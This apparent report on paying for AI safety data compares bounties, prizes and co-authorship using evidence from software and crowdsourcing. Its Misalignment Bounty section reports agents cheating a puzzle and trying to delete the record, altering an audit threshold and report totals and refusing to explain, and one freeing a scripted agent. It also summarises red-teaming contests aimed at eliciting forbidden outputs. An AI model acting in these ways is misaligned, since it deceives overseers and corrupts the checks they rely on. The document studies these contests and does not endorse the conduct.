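Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a much cheaper contest, the Misalignment Bounty, from 5 August to 9 September 2025. The organisers wanted reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. Despite its name, it was in practice a prize contest, because they gave awards to the most compelling entries.

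Each entrant submitted a prompt, a description and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on o3, an OpenAI model, in each environment. It used another language model to search the records of these runs for signs of misalignment, and people then reviewed the examples before choosing winners. Turtayev and colleagues selected nine of the 295 submissions for awards totaling $3,750, with one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

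In the entry that won the top award, the agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between stacks one at a time. Its instructions were to work out the moves without writing a program. The agent wrote a program that generated all 255 moves, then tried to delete the puzzle software's record of the cheating. In one of the $500 entries, a checking script rejected an agent's financial audit for finding too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the total in its report by hand. It later refused to explain how it had completed the task.

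The average return was $12.71 per submission, too little to pay for the time needed to build a working environment. Entrants didn't know how many others would take part or how many awards there would be, so some may have expected more. Many must also have been interested in the problem or wanted to draw attention to it.

Palisade published the submissions it received, including the 286 that won nothing. The Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench put only their winners' datasets online. A full set of submissions is more useful for some kinds of research because it shows which attempts to provoke misbehaviour did not impress the judges. Palisade did not test how small changes to the prompts would affect the results, but other researchers can now do so.

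The judging criteria made the winners an unusual sample. The first of the eight criteria was "viral potential", which meant that people should find a scenario interesting enough to share. Non-experts also had to grasp the threat easily, and the entrant had to be able to explain the scenario in two or three sentences. These requirements were reasonable for a contest meant to raise awareness of AI risks, but they favour vivid behaviour over common or harmful behaviour. An agent that destroys the evidence of its cheating makes a better story than one that slightly overstates its test results, even if the second problem is far more frequent. The winning entries therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave or which kinds of misbehaviour do the most damage. Publishing the losing entries helps only a little, because entrants who had read the criteria would have chosen their submissions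 to fit.

Another criterion was that the misbehaviour should arise without a contrived prompt. This was hard to enforce, since entrants could keep revising a prompt until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use, and they highlight suggestive wording in the winning prompts. In another $500 entry, an agent whose job was to send faulty agents for destruction tried to free one that had pleaded with it and threatened it. The faulty agent's lines were scripted, so the entry shows how a model responded to a staged, dramatic situation. The unprompted cases in METR's MALT dataset are closer to what a researcher would need to study ordinary behaviour.

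### Paying people to break models

Red-teaming contests, where people try to make an AI system fail, can produce far more data. AISI and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants tried to get 22 models, whose identities were hidden, to do any of 44 forbidden things, such as giving away confidential information. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

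The organisers paid $171,800 to 161 of the thousands of people who took part. They offered prizes for several achievements, including being the first to succeed against a particular model and spotting models that refused harmless requests. The ten highest-ranked entrants shared about $53,700, or 31% of the total, and were fast-tracked to job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Assuming at least 2,000 people entered, the average payout was at most $86 per entrant.

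The organisers paid less than $3 in prize money for each successful attempt, but this understates the cost of the data. It excludes the work of running the contest and judging the results, and many successes were probably variations on one another. The top five people all finished with exactly 924 distinct successes, which seems to have been the maximum possible, so the organisers ranked them by speed.

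The results allow a rough comparison between models. Attempts succeeded 1.47% of the time against the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.49% of the time against the least resistant, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These rates depend partly on how entrants chose to spend their time. Entrants had about 14,000 conversations with OpenAI's o3, which was added towards the end, and more than 50,000 with each of 20 of the other 21 models.

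Outsiders received much less of the data than the sponsors did. Gray Swan published success rates for all 22 models but left seven of the models anonymous at their developers' request. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers that had helped pay for the prizes got the full set of attacks to test their next models. A research paper that July described a benchmark made from a selection of the attacks.

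Later in 2025, OpenAI held its own contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, targeting gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI announced a prize fund of $500,000 and said it would release an evaluation dataset based on findings it had confirmed. Durner, a participant, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 submissions. Fifteen teams, including prize winners and honourable mentions, presented their work at the closing event. If OpenAI paid out the whole fund, it paid an average of at most $833 per submission.

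Durner describes one team's report that came with code and clear steps for repeating the analysis. Researchers can check such work because they can run the same model themselves, without OpenAI's permission. They can't run Gray Swan's anonymous models themselves, and a developer may change or withdraw a model that is available only through the developer's website.

### When a company keeps the findings

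Some people test AI systems out of curiosity and publish what they find. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that a company could draw these people into a bounty programme and require them to keep their findings private. The company would learn about the faults, but the public might hear less about them than if there had been no bounty. The bounty would also produce no extra testing, because these people would have done the work unpaid.

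The report's example was the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which OpenAI ran in 2022. It received 1,500 entries about faults in ChatGPT's answers and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credits for OpenAI's models, an average of $6.67 per entry. OpenAI had not published the entries when Rethink Priorities wrote about the contest. One researcher thought OpenAI had learned nothing important from them, though some provided further examples of known problems. The researcher attributed this mainly to mistakes in setting up the contest, and suggested asking future entrants for several examples of one specific problem.

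Outsiders knew less about ChatGPT's faults than OpenAI did, so they might have learned more from the entries, even if these were of little use to OpenAI. A large set of complaints could also have shown outsiders which faults people came across most often. Rethink Priorities considered this one of the main benefits of opening such testing to the public, since it expected any single submission to be of little value.

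The worry applies less strongly to the Gray Swan challenge. Most of the 1.8 million attempts would not have been made without the contest, so withholding them removed little that would otherwise have been public. Giving the full dataset only to sponsors also gives developers a reason to help pay for it. But university researchers and developers who didn't sponsor the contest have less data to work with. There is also a case for withholding attacks that still work, at least until developers have had time to respond.

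Rethink Priorities recommended that organisers announce their disclosure policy before a contest opens, and preferred that they publish all submissions they judge to be safe. An announcement takes almost no effort and lets people who care about public access decide whether to enter, but a company could still choose secrecy.

The table compares the six contests. The average return is the prize money divided by the number of entries, or by the number of entrants for the Gray Swan challenge. It excludes judging and administration costs, so the organisers paid more than these figures include.

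| Contest | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Average return | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 99 | 11 third prizes of $5,000 | At most $55,000, from a pool of $250,000 | At most $556 | The 11 winning datasets |
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest (2022) | 1,500 | 20 prizes of $500 in credits | $10,000 in credits | $6.67 in credits | None by mid-2023 |
| SafeBench (2024–25) | Nearly 100 | Three of $50,000 and five of $20,000 | $250,000 | About $2,500 | Papers, code and data for the eight winners |
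| AISI and Gray Swan challenge (2025) | 1.8 million attempts by thousands of people | Prizes to 161 people | $171,800 | At most $86 per person | Success rates for the public, all attacks for co-sponsors |
| Misalignment Bounty (2025) | 295 | One of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250 | $3,750 | $12.71 | All submissions |
| gpt-oss challenge (2025) | More than 600 | Prizes and honourable mentions | $500,000 announced | At most $833 | At least one team's report and code |

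## Does offering money cause more contributions?

A count of submissions cannot answer this, because it leaves out what people would have done without the offer. Let N be the number of useful contributions that people make under a bounty or prize. The effect of the payment is then

net gain = N − A − D − W

A is the number of contributions that people would have made anyway, such as the SafeBench winners that were already under way when the contest opened. D is the other useful work that contributors put aside to take part. W is the work that unpaid contributors stop doing once other people are paid for it. If 100 people send in data, but 40 would have shared it anyway, 25 postpone an equally useful project and five volunteers stop contributing, the net gain is 30, although the organiser sees only the 100 contributions.

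A comparison group that receives no offer gives an estimate of A. D and W are harder to estimate because someone has to follow what contributors and volunteers do elsewhere. D and W can each be negative if the payment leads people to do more unpaid work than before.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of payment for safety datasets, although a small trial would be easy to miss. Researchers pay people to produce such data, but they usually offer everyone the same terms. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset that trains models to rank conflicting instructions correctly, 127 remote workers attacked three versions of a system for a bounty that was usually $510. They made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against a more robust one. The workers evidently tried harder against the more robust model, but this comparison doesn't show how a larger or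 smaller bounty would have changed their effort.

*ChatBench* (2025), which tested how well people answer questions with a chatbot's help, ran one pilot study of 100 participants without a reward for correct answers and another with one. On maths questions, average accuracy was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. Everyone in both pilots had already agreed to take part, so the result concerns effort, not willingness to contribute. Researchers seldom report trying several prices, even in online piecework, where doing so is cheap. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) found only three articles that reported it, or 1.8% of those it reviewed.

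The best evidence on payment therefore comes from other fields, mainly software security, open source software and paid question-answering.

### Higher rewards for security bugs

Google pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the least sensitive systems (Tier 3) unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. For comparison, it used 367 bugs from two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change. All six researchers were affiliated with Google, which gave them access to the company's internal records.

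After the change, the average number of bugs people found each month rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3. The average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. In the comparison programmes, the number of bugs rose by 11%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the higher rewards caused the increase by fitting one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the lines at that point. They estimated a jump of ten bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more. The increase in the total could therefore have come from an existing trend or ordinary variation. The increase also disappeared when they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate bounty programme with its own publicity in October 2024.

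The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Google received three more Tier 0 reports a month after the change, and the jump estimated from the trend lines was 2.3 (p = 0.028). Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Both increases remained without the cloud bugs. However, the published proportions imply small counts, with about half a dozen Tier 0 bugs in the whole period before the change and about 20 in the six months after it.

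Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in pay. The estimate was 0.21 for all bugs, so doubling the average payment was associated with about 21% more bugs. It was 1.34 for exceptional reports and 7.24 for Tier 0, but the Tier 0 confidence interval, from 2.2 to 32.4, is too wide to use for budgeting.

These figures also give a rough cost for each extra bug report. The average payment times the number of bugs gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards led to all 13 extra reports, each one cost Google about $11,500. That is nearly three times the average payment, because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported at the old rates. The increase may still have been worth the money, since more of the bugs were serious.

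The higher rewards don't seem to have attracted more people, since about as many as before submitted a first report each month. People who had taken part before the change found more Tier 0 and exceptional bugs, while the share of bugs in Tier 2 fell from about 29% to 14%. This suggests that some of them moved from less valuable targets to more valuable ones, which is what Google wanted.

A small group of newcomers also found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of them had moved from Google's other programmes. They may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case part of Google's gain was work that those companies lost. Or they may have put in more hours because the pay was better. A funder who cares about the total supply of safety work would need to know which explanation is right, but the data don't show this.

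Wang and colleagues think two kinds of people report bugs. Professionals treat bug hunting as a major source of income, so they respond to higher rewards. Others come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile. Contributors of safety data may divide in a similar way. A modest flat fee might be enough to bring in transcripts of misbehaviour that people happen to have seen, while larger payments would matter more for evaluation tasks that take weeks to build.

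### What happened to Python's unpaid maintainers

Google had been paying for bugs for years, so its change can only show the effect of paying a different amount. A bounty for the programming language Python introduced payment for work that people had previously done for free. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, began to reward outsiders who found unknown security flaws in Python. Python's maintainers did not claim rewards because they had a conflict of interest.

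Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, used data from 2012 to 2019 to compare 75 of these maintainers with 75 similar maintainers of Java, which the bounty did not cover. Relative to the Java group, the Python maintainers filed 48% fewer bug reports after the bounty began. They also filed 38% fewer suggestions for new features, for which the bounty paid no one. The quality of their reports didn't change measurably.

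Outsiders meanwhile reported many more bugs, which nearly made up for the decline in maintainers' reports. Counting only outsiders' reports would therefore make the bounty look much more successful than counting all reports. But the total can also mislead, because Python's automated tests also led to fewer bug reports after 2013. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that Python had fewer bugs left to find, which is a benefit of the bounty.

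The drop in suggestions is harder to explain as good news, because outsiders did not make up for it. Zhou and colleagues think maintainers get ideas for improvements while tracking down bugs, so maintainers had fewer ideas once other people did the tracking. Most of the 13 maintainers who answered a survey agreed that working on bugs helped them propose features. Maintainers may also have resented being left unpaid, but Zhou and colleagues tested for a loss of interest in Python and did not think it explained the results.

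A funder could cause a similar loss by paying outsiders to find faulty questions in a benchmark while the people who write its new questions work unpaid. The risk is smaller for a bounty on new datasets, because one person's dataset doesn't leave others with less to contribute, and it takes over less of the maintainers' usual work.

### Bounties and sponsorship in open source

Bountysource was a website where anyone could offer money to whoever fixed a particular problem in an open source project. In *Studying the Association between Bountysource Bounties and the Issue-Addressing Likelihood of GitHub Issue Reports* (2020), Jiayuan Zhou, Shaowei Wang and colleagues examined 5,445 of these bounties, worth $406,425 in all. Developers were more likely to solve a problem if the bounty was offered early and the project often used bounties. The size of the bounty mattered most in projects that had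 never used bounties before.

These are associations and may not be causal, because people choose which problems to put money on. They may choose important problems that developers were about to fix anyway, which would make bounties look more effective than they are, or stubborn ones that nobody wants to work on, which would make bounties look less effective. A funder that offers its largest bounties for the datasets it finds hardest to obtain will have the same trouble interpreting its results.

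In May 2019, GitHub introduced another kind of payment through its Sponsors programme, which lets people and companies give money to developers whose work they value, usually without commissioning specific work. In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used records of about 100,000 GitHub users to estimate the programme's effects. After the launch, developers who signed up to receive sponsorship created 54% more new projects than similar developers who did not. But once developers received their first sponsorship, they created 16% fewer new projects than those who had signed up but not yet found a sponsor, though they made about as many changes to code as before.

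The 54% estimate probably overstates the programme's effect. Conti and colleagues did not know when each person signed up, so they counted everyone who had joined by June 2022 as a participant from the start. If someone became very active in 2020 and joined in 2021 as a result, their 2020 activity would be counted as an effect of the programme. The comparison group were people who had been active in early 2018, some of whom would have lost interest in GitHub by 2022 anyway. The two groups were on similar trends before the launch, but that doesn't rule out bias after it.

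Conti and colleagues attribute the 16% decline to crowding out, meaning that payment made developers less keen on the work itself. They considered whether developers were disappointed by the small sums, but the amount doesn't seem to have mattered much, because GitHub at first matched donations up to $5,000 per developer and the end of this matching had no detectable effect. Another possible reason is that developers could promise sponsors priority support or an hour of consulting, which would take time from new projects even if the developers enjoyed their work as much as ever.

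Medappa and Tunc, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found a somewhat different result for the same programme. Sponsored developers did more maintenance, but sponsorship had little effect on the creation of new software except among those most involved in the community. Sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Money may increase maintenance more than creation if people already enjoy creating things and find maintenance dull. That would suit safety benchmarks, since Solanke found that many have code nobody has updated for some time.

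### More effort without better answers

Google Answers was a service where people posted a question with a price attached, and approved researchers could answer it for 75% of that price. In 2005, Chen, Ho and Kim posted 100 real questions there from a library's reference service, most of which would take 30 to 90 minutes to answer (*Knowledge Market Design*, 2008). They offered $20 for a quarter of the questions and $30 for another quarter. For the rest, they offered $20 plus a $10 tip, which was guaranteed for half of these questions and depended on a satisfactory answer for the other half.

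The researchers answered 76 questions, and Chen and colleagues analysed 75 of them. Eight trained raters judged each answer without knowing its price. Chen and colleagues used answer length to measure effort, after finding that longer answers had generally taken more time across 14 cases (a correlation of 0.64).

Their main result was that a higher price led to longer answers but not better ones. The finding on length depends on 125 additional answers from the service's archive, where ordinary users had chosen the prices. With these included, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words. Users probably offered more for questions that needed long answers, so this correlation could exist even if no researcher responded to the price. Among the 75 answers from the experiment itself, the estimate was seven more words per dollar with a standard error of 23, which is compatible with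 no effect or a large one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about effort. It also provides no evidence that a higher price improved quality, though a difference of $10 may have been too small to matter. Researchers with better ratings from past customers gave better answers.

Another field experiment, by Harper and colleagues, found that higher prices did improve answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the raters. Harper's raters judged each paid answer together with any unpaid comments, and they were English undergraduates, who might have mistaken length for quality. Anyone who pays for safety data could similarly mistake size for quality by judging a dataset on its number of examples.

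Price also had little connection with whether a question got an answer. In a sample of 10,317 questions from the archive, researchers had answered 38% of those priced at $5 or less, 39% of those between $25 and $100, and 46% of those above $100. Harder questions may have carried higher prices, which would hide some of the effect of price. On Taskcn, a Chinese site where people competed for rewards, Chen and colleagues report that larger rewards brought more views but not more submissions.

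The results on quality may be mixed because effort improves some kinds of work more than others. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which bonuses worked if people believed that trying harder would improve the result. Someone who spends an extra hour looking for shortcuts in an agent task will often find one, but another hour of writing variations of the same jailbreak may add very little.

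### When a payment puts people off

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They paid 160 students in Israel a fixed fee to attend and gave them a 50-question test. Students offered nothing more answered about 28 questions correctly on average. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged about 23, and those offered one or three shekels averaged about 34. In another experiment, school pupils collected donations for charity. They raised the most when unpaid, less when paid 10% of what they collected, and least when paid 1%.

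An offer of money can change how people see a task. Conti and colleagues describe a theory by Bénabou and Tirole in which payment makes people suspect that the work is difficult or dull, or that the payer doubts they would do it otherwise. In terms of the condition in the first section, the offer lowers m, the value a person puts on the work itself, by some amount k. A person then contributes if

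m − k + r + pB ≥ c

The offer makes people more likely to contribute only if pB, the expected payment, is greater than k, the amount the offer takes off the value they put on the work. In the earlier example, pB was $1,600. If k is $2,000, the organiser will lose some volunteers and gain no others like them.

This matters less for people who already regard the work as a job, because they have less enjoyment or goodwill to lose. Google's higher rewards didn't visibly put anyone off, and an experiment on Google Answers found no detectable drop in answer quality at $30 compared with $20. But people were already being paid in both cases, so neither shows what happens when an organiser first introduces money.

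Paid work can even encourage free work. In May 2016 Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, began letting contributors charge for live talks. In *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover*, Wang, Li and Hui (2022) matched similar users and compared them before and after this change. According to a summary by HKUST (2022), the university where two of the three work, the paid talks led to more free answers in the short run without lowering their quality, perhaps because good free answers helped the speakers build a reputation and sell tickets. People who sell red-teaming services might publish free datasets for the same reason.

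Payment seems most likely to crowd out voluntary contributions when an organiser offers small sums to people who would otherwise volunteer, such as academics or hobbyists. It seems least likely to do so with contractors and professional red-teamers. Some volunteers don't mind a token payment, such as the reader who offered to write MIRI's stories for a dollar a step.

### How similar is this work to making safety data?

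The table compares the four settings with the most detailed evidence on features that could change how people respond to money.

| Setting | Skill and time | Checking | Public credit | Closest safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bug bounty | Specialist; a bug can take months to find | Google's engineers assess each report | Matters less to professionals, who rely on the income | Red-teaming |
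| Python bug bounty | Specialist; time varies widely | Other contributors review public reports | Names appear on a public record | Finding faults in a shared benchmark |
| GitHub Sponsors | Specialist; open-ended | Sponsors judge a developer's past work | High, since projects and profiles are public | Upkeep of datasets |
| Google Answers | Skill at searching; usually under two hours | The customer rates the answer | Ratings are visible to customers | Writing or labelling short examples |

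Bug hunting most closely resembles red-teaming. Both require skill and may turn up nothing, and the organiser can often confirm a success by repeating the attack. An evaluation task or a set of training examples is harder to judge, because it can work as described and still measure the wrong thing. Bug hunters can also sell to many companies and expect to use their skills again next year, whereas someone who learns to build tasks for one bounty may find that it closes, as METR's contributors did.

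Google Answers is the only setting in the table where researchers chose the prices, but its short, self-contained jobs are the least like building a dataset over several weeks. On this evidence, higher pay will probably draw experienced people towards the data a funder values most. There is much less reason to expect it to attract many new people or improve each person's work.

### A trial that would settle it

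A funder could test this by randomly varying the payment it offers for comparable dataset requests. Suppose it wants evaluation tasks that would take a professional about five hours to complete. At METR's rate of $300 an hour, each task would pay $1,500. The funder could offer some potential contributors $1,500, some $150 and some only public credit. The $150 offer would test for crowding out. Everyone would get the same instructions, feedback and deadline.

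If people could see all the offers, they would skip the unpaid requests and answer the paid ones, and the trial would exaggerate the effect of money. The funder should therefore assign payments to separate groups, such as university departments or online communities, and show each group only one price. Some people will hear about other offers anyway, so the funder should ask contributors at the end which offers they knew about.

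The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose contributors deliver an acceptable task for 20% of requests without payment and 40% with $1,500. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the funder needs about 80 requests at each price, and more if people in the same group tend to behave alike. Chen, Ho and Kim had 25. In this example the funder would receive 32 paid tasks and 16 unpaid ones, and pay out $48,000, less than half of what METR spent on its bounty. The cost of each additional task is

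(total cost with payment − total cost without) ÷ (accepted tasks with payment − accepted tasks without)

or $48,000 ÷ 16 = $3,000, twice the advertised price. Total cost should include the staff time spent reviewing submissions, because a higher price may also attract more bad ones.

The main outcome should be the number of tasks that reviewers accept without knowing the price. Sign-ups and expressions of interest are poor substitutes. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, by Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 45% of experts who received a standard invitation said they were willing to contribute to Wikipedia, compared with 51% of those told that an article matched their expertise. But none of the changes to the invitation significantly affected what the experts actually contributed.

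The funder would also need to measure several things that bounty organisers have not usually reported:

- Existing work. Before they see a price, people should list any suitable tasks they have already built or started.
- Displaced work. The funder should track the public code, datasets and papers of everyone it invited, including those who declined, for six months before and after the offer.
- Willingness to volunteer later. Some months after the payments end, every group should receive the same unpaid request. A weaker response from the groups that had been paid would be evidence of lasting crowding out.
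- Use. A year later, the funder should check which tasks researchers have run on new models.

Data that already exists needs a separate trial, because contributors only have to share it, not produce it. The funder could ask research groups that hold unpublished transcripts to share them, and offer some of the groups payment for the staff time involved. There may be too few large AI companies for a trial among them to detect an effect of payment.

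## What else makes people build and share safety data?

Bounties and prizes account for only a small part of existing safety data. University researchers need publications, volunteers want to learn or to help, and companies sometimes gain from letting outsiders use their tests. In the condition from the first section, these motives raise m, the value a person puts on the work itself, or r, the gain in reputation. Data-sharing rules instead make something people already want, such as a published paper, depend on releasing the data.

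### Credit for papers about data

Careers in machine learning depend heavily on papers and citations, and for a long time researchers earned more credit for a new model than for the data behind it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) compared datasets to other technical infrastructure, whose builders get little reward even though many people rely on it, and argued that conferences should give papers about data more recognition.

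For *Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and five colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who applied AI in high-stakes fields such as health and lending. Of these, 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes damage later in the project. Incentives were one cause, since building models brought prestige while data work was slow and brought little credit. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes the same attitude among a project's partners, who valued AI as a tool against hate speech but often gave much less thought to the data work it needed.

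Researchers now have more places to publish such work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Submissions rose from just under 500 that year to about 1,800 in 2024, while main-track submissions less than doubled. The organisers renamed the datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026. In their call for papers, they promised authors a place in the same proceedings as the main track and a review meant to be equally strict.

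Attitudes toward data work seem to have changed less than the number of papers. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) drew on interviews with people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One called data "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research, and another complained that the discipline put little value on datasets as contributions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) also described data work as undervalued. It proposed that websites that host datasets give each one its own citation, so that the people who built the data get credit, and not only those who wrote a related paper.

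People who have chosen to work on data may overstate how little others value it. A difficult benchmark can bring prestige, and in January 2026 *Nature* published one called Humanity's Last Exam. But the people who write and label a benchmark's examples may see little of the reward. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) followed Tattle, an Indian organisation that tried to pay contributors to a safety benchmark well above the minimum wage. Funders tended to find Tattle's bids expensive, and accepted this one only as a pilot. A data worker who had founded her own firm said that new companies win projects by quoting very low rates. Benchmark papers have gained status, but this doesn't seem to have done much for the pay of the people who write and label the examples.

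NeurIPS also ties the credit for publishing a paper to the release of its data. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers must be able to open a paper's data and code without asking the author for access. If they can't, the organisers can reject the paper without review. Once a paper is accepted, its data must be public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings.

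NeurIPS (2026) lets authors keep a held-out set private, but the public portion must be their main contribution. It allows gated access only if this serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records, and the access procedure is quick, open to a large section of the public and certain to last for many years. Researchers whose safety data is too dangerous to publish will find it hard to earn this kind of credit.

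NeurIPS also requires evidence that a training dataset improves results on some evaluation, such as a test of robustness or alignment; the potential to help is not enough. This is a reasonable check on quality, but it means someone with a set of good example conversations also has to train and test a model. Only six of the 144 open safety datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review were training datasets, and the extra work won't encourage people to make more.

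Authors may gain citations by releasing data even when nobody requires it. In *Data Reuse and the Open Data Citation Advantage* (2013), Heather Piwowar and Todd Vision compared 10,555 studies of gene activity. Those with public data received about 9% more citations, after adjustment for factors such as the journal and the authors' earlier record. More careful researchers may both share more data and write better papers, so the effect of sharing could be smaller. Even a 9% increase would give a paper with 50 citations only four or five more, which probably won't persuade many people to spend weeks tidying their files.

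### Co-authorship and Humanity's Last Exam

Organisers of a large project can offer contributors co-authorship of a paper. A team led by Google did this with BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. Anyone could submit a task on GitHub, reviewers discussed it in public, and contributors whose tasks were accepted could become co-authors. The organisers offered no prize money and received 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, which shows that hundreds of researchers will build test data for credit and interest in the project.

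Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors both authorship and money. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, opened submissions in September 2024, with a prize deadline of 1 November. They asked for questions at the limit of human expertise, in subjects from mathematics to classics. The exam measures academic ability more than safety, and the organisers banned questions about weapons, but it is the largest recent example of this kind of incentive.

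*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, split equally between the best 50 questions, at $5,000 each, and the next 500, at $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, and people with more accepted questions were listed higher. Questions that the organisers kept in a private set also counted.

A contributor typed a question into a website, which tried it on several leading models. If the models failed, people with graduate degrees reviewed the question and helped the contributor improve it, and the organisers or expert reviewers then made the final choice. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports how many questions survived each stage:

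| Stage | Number | Share of the questions sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the website | More than 70,000 | Not applicable |
| Questions that defeated the models and went to reviewers | About 13,000 | 100% |
| Candidates after review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 19% |

The 19% acceptance rate is a minimum because it excludes the private set and questions that were later cut. A web page by the contributor hynwprk, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes an earlier version with 3,000 questions, which would make the rate about 23%.

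Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed. A question that reached the reviewers won about $38 on average and had about a 4% chance of winning any prize. Its chance of earning authorship was more than four times as high. Most contributors who considered these odds should therefore have expected authorship but no prize money.

Contributors' own accounts support this. A blogger who won no prize wrote in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) that he valued the chance to study the models' strengths and weaknesses and to get his name on an important paper. The contributor hynwprk had 14 questions accepted and won $500, or about $36 a question. He was also pleased that co-authoring a paper with the mathematician Richard Stanley had reduced his Erdős number, which counts the co-authorship links between a researcher and Paul Erdős, to three. Earth Anderson,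 a history PhD student, was determined to have history represented, according to the University of Arkansas' *History Graduate Student's Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions*.

These people may also have wanted the money, and we can't tell from their accounts what they would have done without it. *EternalMath* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to generate mathematics questions automatically, states that Humanity's Last Exam "required" its prize pool to attract so many experts, but this is an assumption. Everyone was offered both money and authorship, and both depended on getting a question accepted, so the results can't show how many people would have taken part for authorship alone.

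When the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* announced the prizes, the organisers had already received questions from researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. *sweenesm's Shortform* (sweenesm, 2025), a contributor's notes, reports that submissions stayed open after the prize deadline. The Humanity's Last Exam paper lists more than 200 "late contributors" separately. Some of them probably wrote questions for credit alone, although they may have heard about the project only because the prizes publicised it.

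A trial like the one outlined in the previous section could separate the motives by offering some groups authorship, others money, and the rest both. BIG-bench can't provide the missing comparison, because its tasks usually took more work than a single exam question and the two projects recruited people in different years.

Authorship also becomes less valuable as more people share it. The journal article lists the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a "contributors consortium" as authors, with individual names at the end. In *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, on Economist Writing Every Day, the blogger says he was surprised to find the article in *Nature* because the organisers had not kept all their co-authors informed. He was happy with the outcome, but a junior researcher who needed to show a hiring committee their own contribution might benefit less.

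Ranking authors by number of questions could also cause trouble in a safety project, because it rewards someone who writes 14 short questions over someone who spends the same time on one. That may be fine for an exam, but evaluation tasks for agents can take weeks to build and test. An organiser who copied the scheme would need to give more credit for larger or better tasks.

### Learning, jobs and belief in the cause

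Some people volunteer with no prospect of authorship. In early 2023, OpenAssistant asked the public to write and rate conversations for training an open alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. In the organisers' survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26, so they did not represent the public well. People who volunteer because they enjoy AI are likely to resemble one another, which matters if they are judging which answers are offensive or dangerous.

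Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm, attracted different people by asking for examples in languages that AI developers often neglect. Its 2,997 contributors came from 119 countries and wrote about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Many of them presumably wanted AI systems to work in their own language, much as Anderson wanted questions about history. This motive could be especially useful for safety data, which is mostly in English, because the people who care about a gap can often fill it.

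Surveys of open source developers add detail about volunteers' motives. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 developers for *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005) and found that enjoyment, especially feeling creative, was the strongest predictor of how many hours they put in. About 40% of them were paid for the work, so enjoyment and pay often went together. Marco Gerosa and colleagues surveyed 242 contributors for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021). Learning and intellectual stimulation were still important, and reputation was a more common motive than in older surveys. Experienced contributors' motives often shifted towards altruism, while newcomers' motives shifted towards career, fun and learning.

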